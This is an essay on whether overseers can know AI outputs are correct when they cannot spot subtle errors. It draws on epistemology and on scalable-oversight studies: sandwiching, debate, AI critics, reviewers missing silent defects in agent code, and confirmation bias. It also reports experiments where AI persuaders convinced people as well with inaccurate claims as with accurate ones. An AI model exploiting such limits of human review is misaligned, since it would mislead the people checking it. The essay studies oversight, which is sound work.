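# Whether humans can know AI outputs are correct without being able to tell the errors apart

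## What does it mean to know that an AI output is correct?

A person can form a true belief about the thing in front of her even though she would have believed the same of a convincing counterfeit. Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge, have long disagreed about whether her belief counts as knowledge. The problem is now practical because AI systems write programs, analyses and mathematical proofs that someone, the overseer, must accept or reject. A subtle error is a mistake that leaves an output looking correct to the overseer who inspects it. The question is whether an overseer who cannot tell correct outputs from subtly wrong ones can still know that a given output is correct.

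### The editor's case

Suppose a journal editor receives a long proof from an AI system. She doesn't know enough mathematics to judge it. She reads it carefully and finds no flaw, but she would also have found none if the fortieth lemma had contained a subtle error. Specialists have checked all 1,000 of the system's earlier proofs of this kind and found 970 correct and 30 wrong. Assume for now that the specialists' verdicts are right and that the new proof is representative of its kind, though both assumptions are generous.

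The editor might know that this proof is correct, which of the system's proofs are wrong, or how reliable the system is. Reliability is the proportion of a source's outputs that are correct over a stated range of tasks (97%, for long proofs of this kind). People usually don't distinguish between these kinds of knowledge when they talk about "trusting the system", but the editor can know how reliable it is without knowing which proofs are wrong. If the specialists send her only their totals, she knows the system's reliability as well as they do, but given all 1,000 proofs, she could do no better than chance at picking out the 30 incorrect ones. She cannot discriminate, that is, respond differently to correct and incorrect cases more often than chance would allow.

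Reading the new proof does not improve her position, and a short calculation shows why. Let C stand for "the proof is correct" and L for "the proof looks correct to her". Bayes' theorem gives

P(C | L) = 0.97 × P(L | C) / [0.97 × P(L | C) + 0.03 × P(L | not C)].

If an overseer has some ability to tell correct outputs from incorrect ones, P(L | C) is larger than P(L | not C), and finding no flaw raises her probability that the output is correct above 0.97. For the editor the two are equal, so her probability is still 0.97 after reading. The editor is a limiting case, since real overseers catch some errors and miss others.

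None of this settles whether she knows that the proof is correct. A sceptic will point out that she would have accepted the 30 incorrect proofs just as readily. Someone less sceptical will reply that people know many things from evidence that leaves room for error, and that 970 successes in 1,000 is better evidence than most people have for most of their beliefs.

### Why overseers face the question now

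AI researchers treat the editor's predicament as part of scalable oversight. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, define this as the ability to supervise models reliably, through labels, reward signals or critiques, even after the models reach and pass broadly human-level performance. They studied it with a design called sandwiching, in which participants work with a model that is more capable than they are at a task but less capable than experts. The participants get no expert help, and experts mark the results at the end. In a first trial, which used answer keys in place of experts, people who questioned an unreliable AI assistant beat the assistant alone by about 10 percentage points and their own unaided scores by up to 36. Bowman and colleagues write that such participants have no straightforward way to be certain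 that any of their decisions is correct, but that the method should give them enough "justified confidence" to do without the experts. Whether justified confidence amounts to knowledge is a separate question.

A large real case arose in mathematics in October 2026, when OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, produced largely by an unreleased model, that claimed full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reported four days later that 42% of the results came with a complete certificate in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks each step of a proof. Nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. The rest of the results awaited human readers. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), the mathematician Melissa Lee describes a senior colleague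 who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. Applying that policy to the system in the editor's case would discard 970 correct proofs to avoid 30 bad ones.

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day or so because of a sign error, and revised 14 others. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts with finding the error, while Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* relays OpenAI's statement that an internal audit caught the problems. Infobae also reports that Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to prove correct or fixable, but expects some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Like the editor, he has a rough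 idea of the proportion of failures but no list of them.

### What knowledge requires

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) sets out the traditional analysis, on which a person knows something if and only if it is true, she believes it, and she is justified in believing it. If the editor's proof contains an error, she does not know that it is correct, however good her grounds. She must also believe it outright, which is closer to a commitment than to high confidence, so if she merely thinks it is "probably fine", she may not meet the belief condition. The justification condition rules out lucky guesses, such as a confident call on a coin toss that happens to be right.

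Philosophers disagree about what justifies a belief. Internalists hold that justification depends only on the believer's internal states, such as the evidence she has. On that view, the editor needs the specialists' totals, or something equally good, before she may believe that a proof is correct. Process reliabilists hold that a belief is justified when it comes from a process that tends to produce a high proportion of true beliefs. If 97% counts as high, accepting this system's proofs is such a process, and it would be even if the editor had never heard of the totals.

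Gettier's *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (1963) showed that a belief can be true and justified without being knowledge. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* retells a shorter example from Bertrand Russell. A woman looks at a clock that reads noon, and it is noon, but unknown to her the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. Her belief is true and she has good reason for it, but she does not know the time, because only luck made her right. The editor would also lack knowledge if she missed a flaw in a proof and concluded that the theorem was true, when it happened to be true anyway. So calling a proof "correct" has to mean that its argument works, since a flawed proof can still reach a true conclusion.

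Some kinds of luck don't prevent knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who wins an encyclopedia in a raffle and corrects many of his mistakes by reading it. He was lucky to get the book, but he still knows what he learned from it. Similarly, the editor may know that a proof is correct even if she was lucky that it came from a good system rather than a poor one. It is much less clear that she can know this if she was also lucky to receive one of the system's correct proofs rather than one of its wrong ones.

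Many epistemologists describe the harmful kind of luck in terms of safety. A belief is safe if, formed as it was, it could not easily have been false. The main defenders of this condition, Timothy Williamson, Duncan Pritchard and Ernest Sosa, define "easily" in terms of close possible worlds, which are ways things might have gone that differ little from how they did go. The woman's belief about the time is unsafe because she might have glanced at the stopped clock ten minutes earlier. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Williamson's and Sosa's versions allow no false belief in any close world, while Pritchard's allows a few, as long as none is in the very closest worlds.

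The safety condition needs adjusting for mathematics, because a true theorem could not have been false and a valid argument could not have been invalid, so any belief in either would automatically count as safe. Pritchard therefore also asks whether the same method could easily have led the person to a false belief in some other proposition. For the editor, the question is whether the system could easily have sent her a flawed proof that she would have accepted. Because safety concerns one belief on one occasion, a source's high reliability over a range of tasks does not by itself make the belief safe.

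### Inspection and testimony

A specialist who works through the proof and sees that each step follows knows by her own inspection that it is correct. The editor's knowledge, if she has any, is closer to what philosophers call knowledge by testimony, which means knowing something on another's word. Such knowledge is not inherently inferior. Gelfert (2018) observes in *Testimony* that most philosophers accept testimony as an important source of knowledge and argue mainly about how and when it works. Editors rely on it daily when they take the word of referees.

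The central dispute is whether a hearer needs positive reasons to think a speaker reliable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, reductionists say she does, and that these reasons must not ultimately rest on further testimony. For example, she could believe a friend who says he has a new puppy because, when he said so before, she visited and saw the puppy. Non-reductionists say she has a presumptive right to believe what people tell her unless something counts against it. The editor's totals give her a positive reason to trust the outputs, but she took the specialists' word for those totals, so a strict reductionist will ask what supports her trust in the specialists. For a non-reductionist, 30 known failures in 1,000 might already count against the presumption.

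A proof is also an odd thing to take on trust, because its purpose is to let readers see for themselves that the conclusion follows, without relying on the author's honesty or competence. The editor still has to rely on both. Although the proof gives reasons, she can use it only as she would use a bare statement that the theorem is true.

### Whether a probability would do

The editor has reason to care about knowledge even though she already has a figure of 97%, partly because publishing the proof tells readers flatly that the theorem has been proved. A reader may respond "How do you know?" That response would be strange if she had said only that the system gets about 97 such proofs in 100 right. Some philosophers conclude that people should assert outright only what they know. This fits well with Edward Craig's account of the concept of knowledge, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia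 of Philosophy, which holds that people call someone a knower to flag a reliable informant whose word others may take.

Responsibility follows from assertion. After a retraction the editor can defend her policy of accepting such proofs, since she foresaw that about 3 in 100 would fail. She will find it harder to defend having vouched for that particular one. People with this sort of responsibility do hold back. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, a committee of five physicists is keeping a 1,147-page AI proof about Yang-Mills theory, a framework in physics, out of circulation until its members are convinced that it is correct. (One could read "convinced" as a demand for knowledge, or just for a higher probability.)

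Knowledge also matters to anyone who wants to build on a result. Williamson holds that a person's evidence is exactly what she knows. If he is right, a mathematician who thinks a theorem 97% likely may reason from the fact that it is likely, but she may not use the theorem itself as a premise. This restriction matters because small risks add up. If a theorem rests on ten independent results, each 97% likely to be correct, the chance that all ten are correct is about 74%. With 23 results, it is just below one half. Anyone who holds that 97% is enough for knowledge must therefore say whether a person who knows each of the 23 also knows what she deduces from them together. Errors do spread between results. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that the sign error in OpenAI's release invalidated an argument in one manuscript and affected two related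 ones.

DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, would require still more. In their view, mathematicians come to believe a theorem only after people have read it, criticised it, generalised it and absorbed it into their working culture, and posting a manuscript does none of this. Their paper is a polemic against the October release, and mathematicians surely take a good deal on their colleagues' word in the social process it describes. But their view does explain why a favourable percentage might not convince a mathematician.

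An opposing view is that a well-calibrated probability is all an overseer needs. Her probabilities are well calibrated if, among the outputs to which she assigns 97%, about 97% are correct. She can then decide whether to publish a proof by weighing the possible benefit against the possible harm. If publishing a correct proof has benefit b and publishing a wrong one does harm c, publishing at 97% is worthwhile when 0.97 × b is greater than 0.03 × c, which means a wrong proof does less than about 32 times as much harm as a correct one does good. Two editors with the same probability and the same values of b and c should make the same choice, and it is hard to see what difference it could make that one of them also "knows" the proof is correct. Fred Dretske asked what justification adds for a creature whose beliefs are already reliable, writing "Who needs it, and why?" A defender of probability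 can ask the same about knowledge. She can also reply to the other points by saying that the editor can print the probability beside the theorem instead of asserting the theorem flatly, and that a mathematician who carries the probabilities along will see the risk grow at every step, while someone who treats each result as simply known will not.

The probability view also accounts for stakes. Jason Stanley describes a woman, Hannah, who remembers that her bank was open on a Saturday two weeks ago. When nothing important depends on it, she says she knows the bank will be open tomorrow. When a bill is due and her account is nearly empty, she takes this back, although her evidence is the same. Stanley infers that knowing gets harder as the practical importance of the question rises, a claim that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as deeply controversial. The probability view doesn't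 need this claim. Hannah's probability stays the same, but a mistake would do more harm, so she needs more confidence before she acts.

However, an overseer who says "97%" about every proof the system sends her is perfectly calibrated over the 1,000 without having learned anything about any one of them. The editor also needs good grounds, perhaps knowledge, for thinking that the figure is 97% rather than 67% and that it applies to the proof on her desk. The probability view therefore still requires knowledge, but of the system rather than the proof. Outside the invented case, such figures are rare and imprecise. Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*, reported in June that the best model in a test on ten research-level problems got "six or seven" of them right. With so few problems, one disputed verdict changes the estimate by ten percentage points, and the verdicts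 have to come from specialists. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), written after an earlier round of the same test, says correctness in such cases "is hard to establish without expert review".

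## How well can people tell correct outputs from subtly wrong ones?

The editor in the example is assumed to be unable to pick out the wrong proofs. Most real overseers have some relevant skill, so they may do better. Researchers have tested this by giving people AI outputs that contain known errors and counting how many of the errors they catch.

### How to measure detection

Let e be the share of the system's outputs that are wrong. Let d be the share of the wrong outputs that the overseer flags, and f the share of the correct outputs that she flags. She can tell wrong outputs from correct ones if d is greater than f. If she flags outputs at random, d and f are equal, however many she flags.

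Suppose she accepts every output she does not flag, so that she accepts a share 1 − f of the correct outputs and 1 − d of the wrong ones. The earlier calculation for the editor then takes a general form:

P(correct | accepted) = (1 − e)(1 − f) / [(1 − e)(1 − f) + e(1 − d)].

In the editor's case, e is 3%. Suppose she flags a tenth of the 1,000 proofs for reasons unrelated to their errors, so d and f are both 10%. She rejects 97 correct proofs and 3 wrong ones, and accepts 873 correct and 27 wrong. Since 873 out of 900 is 97%, the proofs she accepts are no more likely to be correct than the original 1,000.

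A specialist might instead catch 80% of the wrong proofs while still flagging 10% of the correct ones. She accepts the same 873 correct proofs but only 6 wrong ones, so 99.3% of what she accepts is correct. However, she cannot say which 6 of her 879 accepted proofs are wrong, because she has already used whatever ability she had to tell. She is in the same position with those 879 as the editor was with the original 1,000, except that the error rate is lower, so the editor's question is less pressing but still unanswered.

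| Overseer | d | f | Correct among accepted | Right decisions per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0% | 0% | 97.0% | 970 |
| Flags at random | 10% | 10% | 97.0% | 876 |
| Specialist | 80% | 10% | 99.3% | 897 |

People in a study who fail to beat simple deference to the AI may still be able to discriminate. As the last column shows, the specialist can discriminate but makes fewer right decisions than someone who accepts everything unread, because she rejects 97 correct proofs while catching 24 wrong ones. Flagging increases the number of right decisions only if e × d is greater than (1 − e) × f, so d must be more than (1 − e)/e times f. If the system is wrong half the time, any ability to discriminate is enough. If it is wrong a quarter of the time, d must be more than three times f, and at the editor's 3% it must be more than 32 times f.

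### Reviewers working without help

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people who knew at least basic Python to complete six small programming tasks each with an AI coding agent. In two of the six, the agent's code contained a silent defect. It broke one of the written requirements or failed on an unusual input, but it passed the automatic checks that participants had to run before handing in their work. The researchers had warned everyone that these checks covered only basic functionality. Participants found and fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases, or 39%. (Some may have noticed a defect without managing to repair it, in which case d is a little higher.)

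The success rate rose with skill, from 17% for the six beginners to 39% for the 23 intermediate programmers and 57% for the seven advanced ones. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The defect mattered even more than skill, since participants resolved one defect in 8% of cases and another in 75%. The value of d therefore depends on both the programmer and the kind of error, and an overseer who does well on one kind can't assume that she will do well on another.

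Alertness seems to matter too. Participants caught 28% of silent defects in the first half of the session and 51% in the second, after they had seen how their earlier solutions had fared. They caught 12 of the 24 silent defects that came directly after a task in which the checks had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when one uneventful task came in between. These samples are small, but they suggest that reviewers quickly become less alert. That is a problem for anyone overseeing a system that is right 97% of the time, because they get few reminders that it can be wrong.

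*EduPanel* (2026), a test of a system in which AI models grade teaching videos, gives both d and f more directly than most studies. Experts reviewed the system's judgements, some of which contained planted errors. They disagreed with 44% of the planted errors (d) and 10% of the correct judgements (f). If the editor rejected wrong and correct proofs at those rates, the share of correct proofs among those she accepted would rise from 97% to 98.1%, but she would still accept 17 of the 30 wrong proofs.

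Experts can do much better or much worse than this, depending on the material. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) collects long solutions to problems in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban (a constructed language), with experts' verdicts on whether each solution was sound and, for most of them, where it went wrong. The expert baseline for judging whether Python programs solved their assigned problems was an F1 score of 0.98. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of accepted solutions that are correct with the share of correct solutions that the reviewer accepts. A single clinician scored 0.55 on 222 answers to deliberately difficult medical questions, of which 62 were correct. Someone who accepted all 222 without reading them would have scored 0.44.

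The hardest errors to identify were in arguments that reached the right verdict by faulty reasoning. In one test, reviewers had to explain what was wrong with the reasoning in such arguments about whether a program worked. Experts' explanations matched the reference explanation in 26% of cases, compared with 60% on a wider set that included arguments with the wrong verdict. Recchia and colleagues point out that the experts often disagreed with one another here, so the task may be partly ambiguous. Even so, this kind of error should worry the editor most, because a proof with a bad step may well have a true conclusion, and testing that conclusion on examples won't reveal the bad step.

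The claim that overseers cannot tell correct outputs from wrong ones is therefore too strong as a generalization. It fits someone like the editor, who lacks the expertise the task demands. Trained reviewers usually do better than chance, but they often miss half or more of the subtle errors.

### Specialists judging their own question

Experts have a better chance of telling correct outputs from subtly wrong ones when they know the problem intimately. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central research questions of two AI papers that were not yet public. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model usage and further credits for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers, and had spent months on the same questions, then graded the results as they would a conference submission. They gave one paper 2 out of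 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections, and rated their own confidence at 4 and 5 out of 5. The agents had done all the engineering, but one grader called it "a huge leap" for the agent to conclude that no usable signal existed after the few it tested had failed.

The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the problem. They flagged both bad papers, which gives a high d on a tiny sample, but they saw no good AI-written paper, so their f is unknown. Kirgis and colleagues make the same point about the AI reviewers that the agents consulted. The agents' own reviewing tool never recommended acceptance in any of about fifteen rounds, but a tool that rejected everything would have done the same. The flaws were also not subtle to the graders, although a reader from another field might have seen only two long technical papers with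 plausible results.

Ordinary expert review is less dependable than this. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, twice had two separate committees review the same papers. Kirgis and colleagues report that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that a rerun would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. The reviewers judged merit as well as correctness, and merit leaves more room for disagreement. But the conference does not expect reviewers to verify every line, so acceptance is weak evidence that a paper has no subtle errors.

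### Confidence is not detection

Participants in the programming study usually felt confident even when they had missed an error, so an overseer who misses most errors may not be able to rely on her own doubt to warn her. In 34 of the 43 cases where participants handed in code with an unresolved silent defect, they rated their confidence that it met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Those who had resolved the defect were hardly more confident. Participants' sense of how thoroughly they had checked was a somewhat better guide, and the same may be true for overseers. Dissanayake and colleagues found that 10 of the 16 people who caught one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves more thorough on the task where they caught it.

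Checking can also make people more confident in a wrong answer. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, gave 106 freelancers 48 two-choice questions each over several weeks, on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban. Participants first gave a probability for each answer. Then they read the answer of GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, knowing it was usually but not always right (it was right on 75% of the questions), and revised their probabilities. Finally, they researched the question online for about 20 minutes and gave their last estimate. On average, this research increased their confidence in GPT-4's answer even when the answer was wrong.

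Their written explanations suggest how this happened. Many had looked for something that contradicted the AI, found nothing, and counted that in its favour. One wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". Finding no contradiction supports an answer only to the extent that the search would have found one if the answer were wrong. A layperson with 20 minutes to check an answer about surgery often would not have found one.

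These participants could tell GPT-4's right answers from its wrong ones a little. They moved less towards GPT-4's answer when it was wrong than when it was right, by a factor of about two in the odds. But the difference was too small to improve their decisions. Their final answers were right 74% of the time, about what they would have scored by copying GPT-4 every time.

Studies of persuasion give another reason not to assume that people who find an output convincing can tell whether it is correct. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 text conversations. In three of them, AI systems and various human persuaders tried to change people's agreement with British policy proposals. The AI systems shifted opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than 56 elite competitive debaters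 did, four of them world champions, although the debaters had chosen the issues, researched them for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. The AI's advantage seems to have come from writing more. Its messages averaged 294 words against the debaters' 54, and when the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

In a study by Hackenburg and colleagues, persuasion depended on how many factual claims a persuader made, and accurate claims worked about as well as inaccurate ones. The people being persuaded seemed largely unable to tell them apart. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up, and inaccurate claims left them feeling just as well informed. The study was not measuring oversight, though. Nobody had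 asked these people to look for mistakes, the conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and most of the effect had worn off some months later. An expert who spends weeks on a proof is in a much better position to find errors. Still, an AI system can make a reader feel convinced and well informed when she hasn't checked anything, so the feeling is poor evidence that she has recognized a correct output.

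### Where assistance helps

Participants in a 2022 trial by Bowman and colleagues did better with an AI assistant than unaided, but questioning the assistant may not have been what helped them. Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed the transcripts and found that, on a set of factual exam questions, participants who ended with the right answer had sent the assistant an average of 4.5 messages, while those who ended with a wrong one had sent 5.6. Accuracy was highest when participants had sent none. This suggests that many participants answered the questions they knew and accepted the assistant's answers on the rest.

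With that strategy, a person and an assistant can together score higher than either would alone, without anyone judging an argument. Suppose the person knows the answers to 30% of the questions and the assistant gets 60% right, whether or not she knows the answer. If she answers what she knows and copies the assistant's answers to the rest, she scores 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.60, or 72%. Her advantage over the assistant disappears once it knows everything she knows, which is the situation scalable oversight is meant for. The reanalysis is only suggestive, because hard questions probably lead to longer conversations and more mistakes anyway. The pattern also did not appear in the other half of the trial, where the questions were about long stories that participants had no time to read in full and prior knowledge would have been little use.

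Recchia's group tested two kinds of help. In the experiment with the 106 freelancers, half also received six AI-written suggestions for researching each answer. They got 73% of the questions right, against 74% for those without the suggestions. Specialists later judged only 39% of the suggestions attached to GPT-4's wrong answers likely to lead a layperson towards the truth. In a preliminary experiment with 192 people, the AI alone scored 75%, people who chatted with an AI before answering scored 69%, and people who first read AI-written arguments for both answers scored 73%. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), a longer version of the same paper, reports that reading both arguments did improve accuracy on the questions that the AI got wrong. Those are the questions where an overseer most needs help, but the improvement was too small to give the method an overall advantage.

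Reading both arguments is a simple form of debate, in which two AI systems defend opposite answers before a judge. In earlier experiments by Michael and colleagues (2023), with human debaters, and by Khan and colleagues (2024), with AI debaters, judges did better with debate than with a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. But Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges using any such method did better than with a leading model that argued for the answer it had chosen. Part of the explanation is that a more accurate adviser is harder to improve on. A judge gains from any ability to tell right answers from wrong ones if the adviser is wrong half the time, but if it is wrong a quarter of the time, she must be more than three times as likely to flag a wrong answer as a correct one to gain anything.

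By the same arithmetic, a system can improve without making the outputs that pass review any safer. Suppose the editor's system makes 10 errors in 1,000 proofs instead of 30, but the specialist would have caught all 20 of the errors that disappear. She used to catch 24 and miss 6, and now she catches 4 and misses 6. Her d has fallen from 80% to 40%, and the proportion of correct proofs among those she accepts is still 99.3%. The evidence so far on whether real systems improve this way depends on the method of oversight. Khan and colleagues found that judges agreed more with stronger single advisers and became less accurate as a result, while stronger debaters made judges more accurate. Recchia and colleagues warn that the benefit of debate may not last on harder problems, where debaters may struggle to put their reasons into words.

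More recent work with stronger models points to a similar difficulty. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani et al., 2026) collected answers from more than 420 laypeople to questions on which GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, was right 69% of the time and the majority answer of the human raters was right 50% of the time. The humans were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of the questions, a little over a quarter of the AI's errors. Perfectly choosing between the human and AI answers would have corrected all of those errors. The best available rule, which chose by how confident each side was, gained only 0.4 percentage points over the AI alone, because the AI was often just as confident when it was wrong.

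Xu and colleagues showed participants the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, on the questions where it was least confident. Accuracy rose from 28% to 38%, but mainly because people adopted correct suggestions. It rose by 17.4 points where the AI was right and by 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant, where the AI was wrong. Breaking each question into parts and giving people only the parts the AI was unsure about worked better for some tasks. It raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long texts and by 10 points on looking up facts, though each figure rests on few questions. It did not help people detect deceptive behaviour. For that task, the AI had divided up the topic of a conversation, such as gardening advice, and left out whether a speaker was acting suspiciously.

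Better displays have also had mixed results. In the user studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants missed small but important errors when they read a log of an AI agent's steps. A new interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but it had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

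AI critics look more promising on detection alone. On the medical answers where a single clinician scored 0.55, the best model tested by Recchia and colleagues scored 0.94, and it correctly described 80% of the flaws, compared with the clinician's 34%. But a correct criticism helps only if the reader can recognize its importance. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human experts, but mixed them in with so many minor ones that the agents gave them all similar weight. A layperson reading such a review might do the same. If she accepts an output because the critic found nothing wrong, she is relying on the critic to rarely miss errors, and she can't tell from its review how often it misses them.

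## Does knowledge require being able to tell the real case from look-alikes?

An overseer who misses many subtle errors will still accept plenty of correct outputs. Whether she knows they are correct depends partly on whether knowledge requires being able to tell the real thing from its look-alikes. Philosophers have mostly studied this question through visual examples involving barns, twins and zoo animals.

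### Barns and façades

Goldman (1976), in *Discrimination and Perceptual Knowledge*, drew on an old sense of "know", meaning "tell apart", that survives in phrases such as "I don't know him from Adam". He proposed that a person knows something only if she can tell the situation in which it is true from every relevant situation in which it is false. She doesn't have to rule out every logically possible way of being wrong, since nobody could. The ones she must be able to rule out in order to know are called relevant alternatives.

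In Goldman's main example, Henry is driving through the countryside and naming things for his son. He gets a good look at a barn and says, "That's a barn." Most people would agree that he knows it is one. In a second version, Henry doesn't know that the district is full of papier-mâché façades that look exactly like barns from the road. He hasn't come across any yet, and the object in front of him is a real barn. Goldman expected most people to deny that Henry knows it is a barn in this version, because Henry would have mistaken a façade in the same spot for a barn.

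Henry's belief is true in both versions and his evidence is the same, so the traditional analysis of knowledge as justified true belief cannot explain the difference. Neither can Goldman's own earlier theory, which required the fact to cause the belief, because a real barn causes Henry's belief both times. The two versions differ in the neighbourhood, and although the object could have been a façade in either one, having façades nearby makes that possibility relevant.

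Goldman tested whether a person can discriminate by asking what the person would have believed if the alternative had been true. Suppose Sam sees Judy in the street and correctly believes she is Judy, and that her identical twin, Trudy, is a relevant alternative. If Sam would have mistaken Trudy for Judy, he does not know that he is looking at Judy. If he would have recognized Trudy, he may well know, even if he can't explain how he tells the twins apart.

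### The zebra and the disguised mule

A few years earlier, Dretske's *Epistemic Operators* (1970) gave an example that poses a problem for this approach. A visitor to a zoo sees striped animals in a pen marked "Zebras". Most people would say that she knows they are zebras. If they are zebras, then they are not mules that the zoo has cleverly disguised as zebras. But does she know that they are not disguised mules? She isn't trained to tell the difference and hasn't checked the animals for paint, so disguised mules would look the same to her.

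In *Are There Counterexamples to the Closure Principle?* (1990), Vogel quotes the passage at length, including Dretske's answer to the objection that such a trick "isn't very likely". Dretske agreed that it was implausible, but he thought the visitor could find it implausible without knowing that no trick had been played. In his view, what she sees is not evidence that the animals aren't disguised mules.

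A small calculation supports his point about what she sees. Suppose that before looking into a pen (and without reading the sign), the visitor gives a 10% probability to a zebra and a one-in-a-million probability to a disguised mule, and otherwise expects some other animal. Seeing stripes rules out the other animals, but a zebra and a disguised mule would look equally striped, so the zebra is still 100,000 times as likely as the mule. The probability of a zebra rises from 10% to nearly 100%, and the probability of a disguised mule rises from one in a million to about one in 100,000. Since what she saw made a disguised mule more likely, it can't be her reason for believing that the animal isn't one. Any reason she has must come from whatever made disguised mules so improbable beforehand.

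The example is a problem because of the closure principle, which Carter and Pritchard (2016) formulate in *Perceptual Knowledge and Relevant Alternatives*. If a person knows one thing and competently deduces another from it while still knowing the first, she also knows the second. The principle is hard to deny. In Vogel's example, if you know your friend is wearing a yellow tie, you must also know that he is wearing a tie.

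The zoo visitor knows that the animal is a zebra, since she can tell zebras from the elephants and penguins that a zoo might plausibly contain. She also knows that no zebra is a disguised mule, and she deduces that this animal is not a disguised mule. By closure, she knows this too. But if knowing this requires being able to tell the animal from a disguised mule, she doesn't know it, because she can't tell them apart. This is a contradiction, so at least one of the assumptions must be false.

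### Which alternatives are relevant?

The seriousness of the problem depends on what makes an alternative relevant, which Goldman left open. He asked whether the façades would matter if they stood only in Sweden, or if a single one had once stood there and was now gone. The circumstances might fix a single correct set of alternatives, but Goldman was more attracted to the view that the word "know" is not that precise. Speakers tend to take an alternative seriously when it is likely or close to the actual situation, or when something has just brought it to mind, such as a class on Descartes's evil demon. On this view, people who disagree about Henry may have different alternatives in mind.

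Dretske counted an alternative as relevant if it might have happened in the existing circumstances had things gone differently. In his example, Brenda did not order dessert. If she had, she would not have thrown it at the waiter or stuffed it in her shoes, so those are not relevant alternatives. He admitted that he was not sure he could make the idea more precise.

Stine (1976), in *Skepticism, Relevant Alternatives, and Deductive Closure*, set a stricter test, under which an alternative is relevant only if there is some reason to believe that it actually holds. She thought that requiring only a reason to believe that it could hold would make too many alternatives relevant. Carter and Pritchard instead count an alternative as relevant if it holds in a nearby possible world, which roughly means that it could easily have been true. They prefer this to a test based on probability because improbable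 events can happen in nearby worlds. A lottery ticket is very unlikely to win, but little about the world would have to change for it to win.

By these tests, disguised mules are not a relevant alternative in an ordinary zoo, but barn façades are relevant in Henry's district. Façades meet Stine's test, however, only if we count reasons that Henry himself does not have.

### Giving up closure

Dretske rejected the closure principle. He held that the visitor knows the animal is a zebra but does not know that it isn't a disguised mule, even after she has made the deduction.

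His theory of perceptual knowledge explains how this could happen. As *Tell Me Something I Don't Know* presents it, an experience is a conclusive reason for a belief if the person would not have had the experience had the belief been false. If there had been no zebra in the pen, it would have been empty or held some other zoo animal, and the visitor would not have seen what she saw. Her experience is therefore a conclusive reason to believe that the animal is a zebra. But it is not a conclusive reason to believe that the animal isn't a disguised mule, because she would have had the same experience if it had been one. The results differ because the first test concerns an ordinary zoo without a zebra, while the second concerns a fraudulent zoo.

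One problem with denying closure is that the visitor could truthfully say, "I know it's a zebra, but I don't know that it isn't a mule painted to look like one." Keith DeRose has called such statements "abominable conjunctions". Echeverri notes in *Perceptual Knowledge, Discrimination, and Closure* that closure also gives a simple explanation of why deduction extends knowledge in fields such as mathematics. Without it, we would need another explanation of why a mathematician knows a theorem she has deduced from lemmas she knows.

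### Knowing without evidence

Stine tried to keep both closure and relevant alternatives. She argued that Dretske changed the alternatives halfway through. When he says the visitor knows the animal is a zebra, he is contrasting zebras with gazelles and antelopes, but when he asks whether she knows it isn't a disguised mule, he adds disguised mules to the alternatives. Stine compared this to using a word in two senses in one argument. If the alternatives stay the same, closure holds. The visitor knows both things if disguised mules are irrelevant, and neither if they are relevant and she cannot rule them out.

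Stine thought that a visitor to a normal zoo knows the animal is not a disguised mule, and needs no evidence for this. Saying so sounds odd because claiming to know something usually suggests that its opposite was a real possibility. Similarly, a man who knows that his wife is in the kitchen would mislead people by saying that she is in the kitchen or the bedroom, although his statement would be true.

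It is hard to accept that someone can know a fact about a particular animal without any evidence for it. Stine borrowed a comparison from J. L. Austin, who pointed out that people know where they live without ever having verified it. But people get plenty of evidence about their address from daily life, even if they never set out to collect it. The visitor likewise knows something about zoos. Stine mentioned that this general knowledge could be counted as evidence, but was not inclined to count it.

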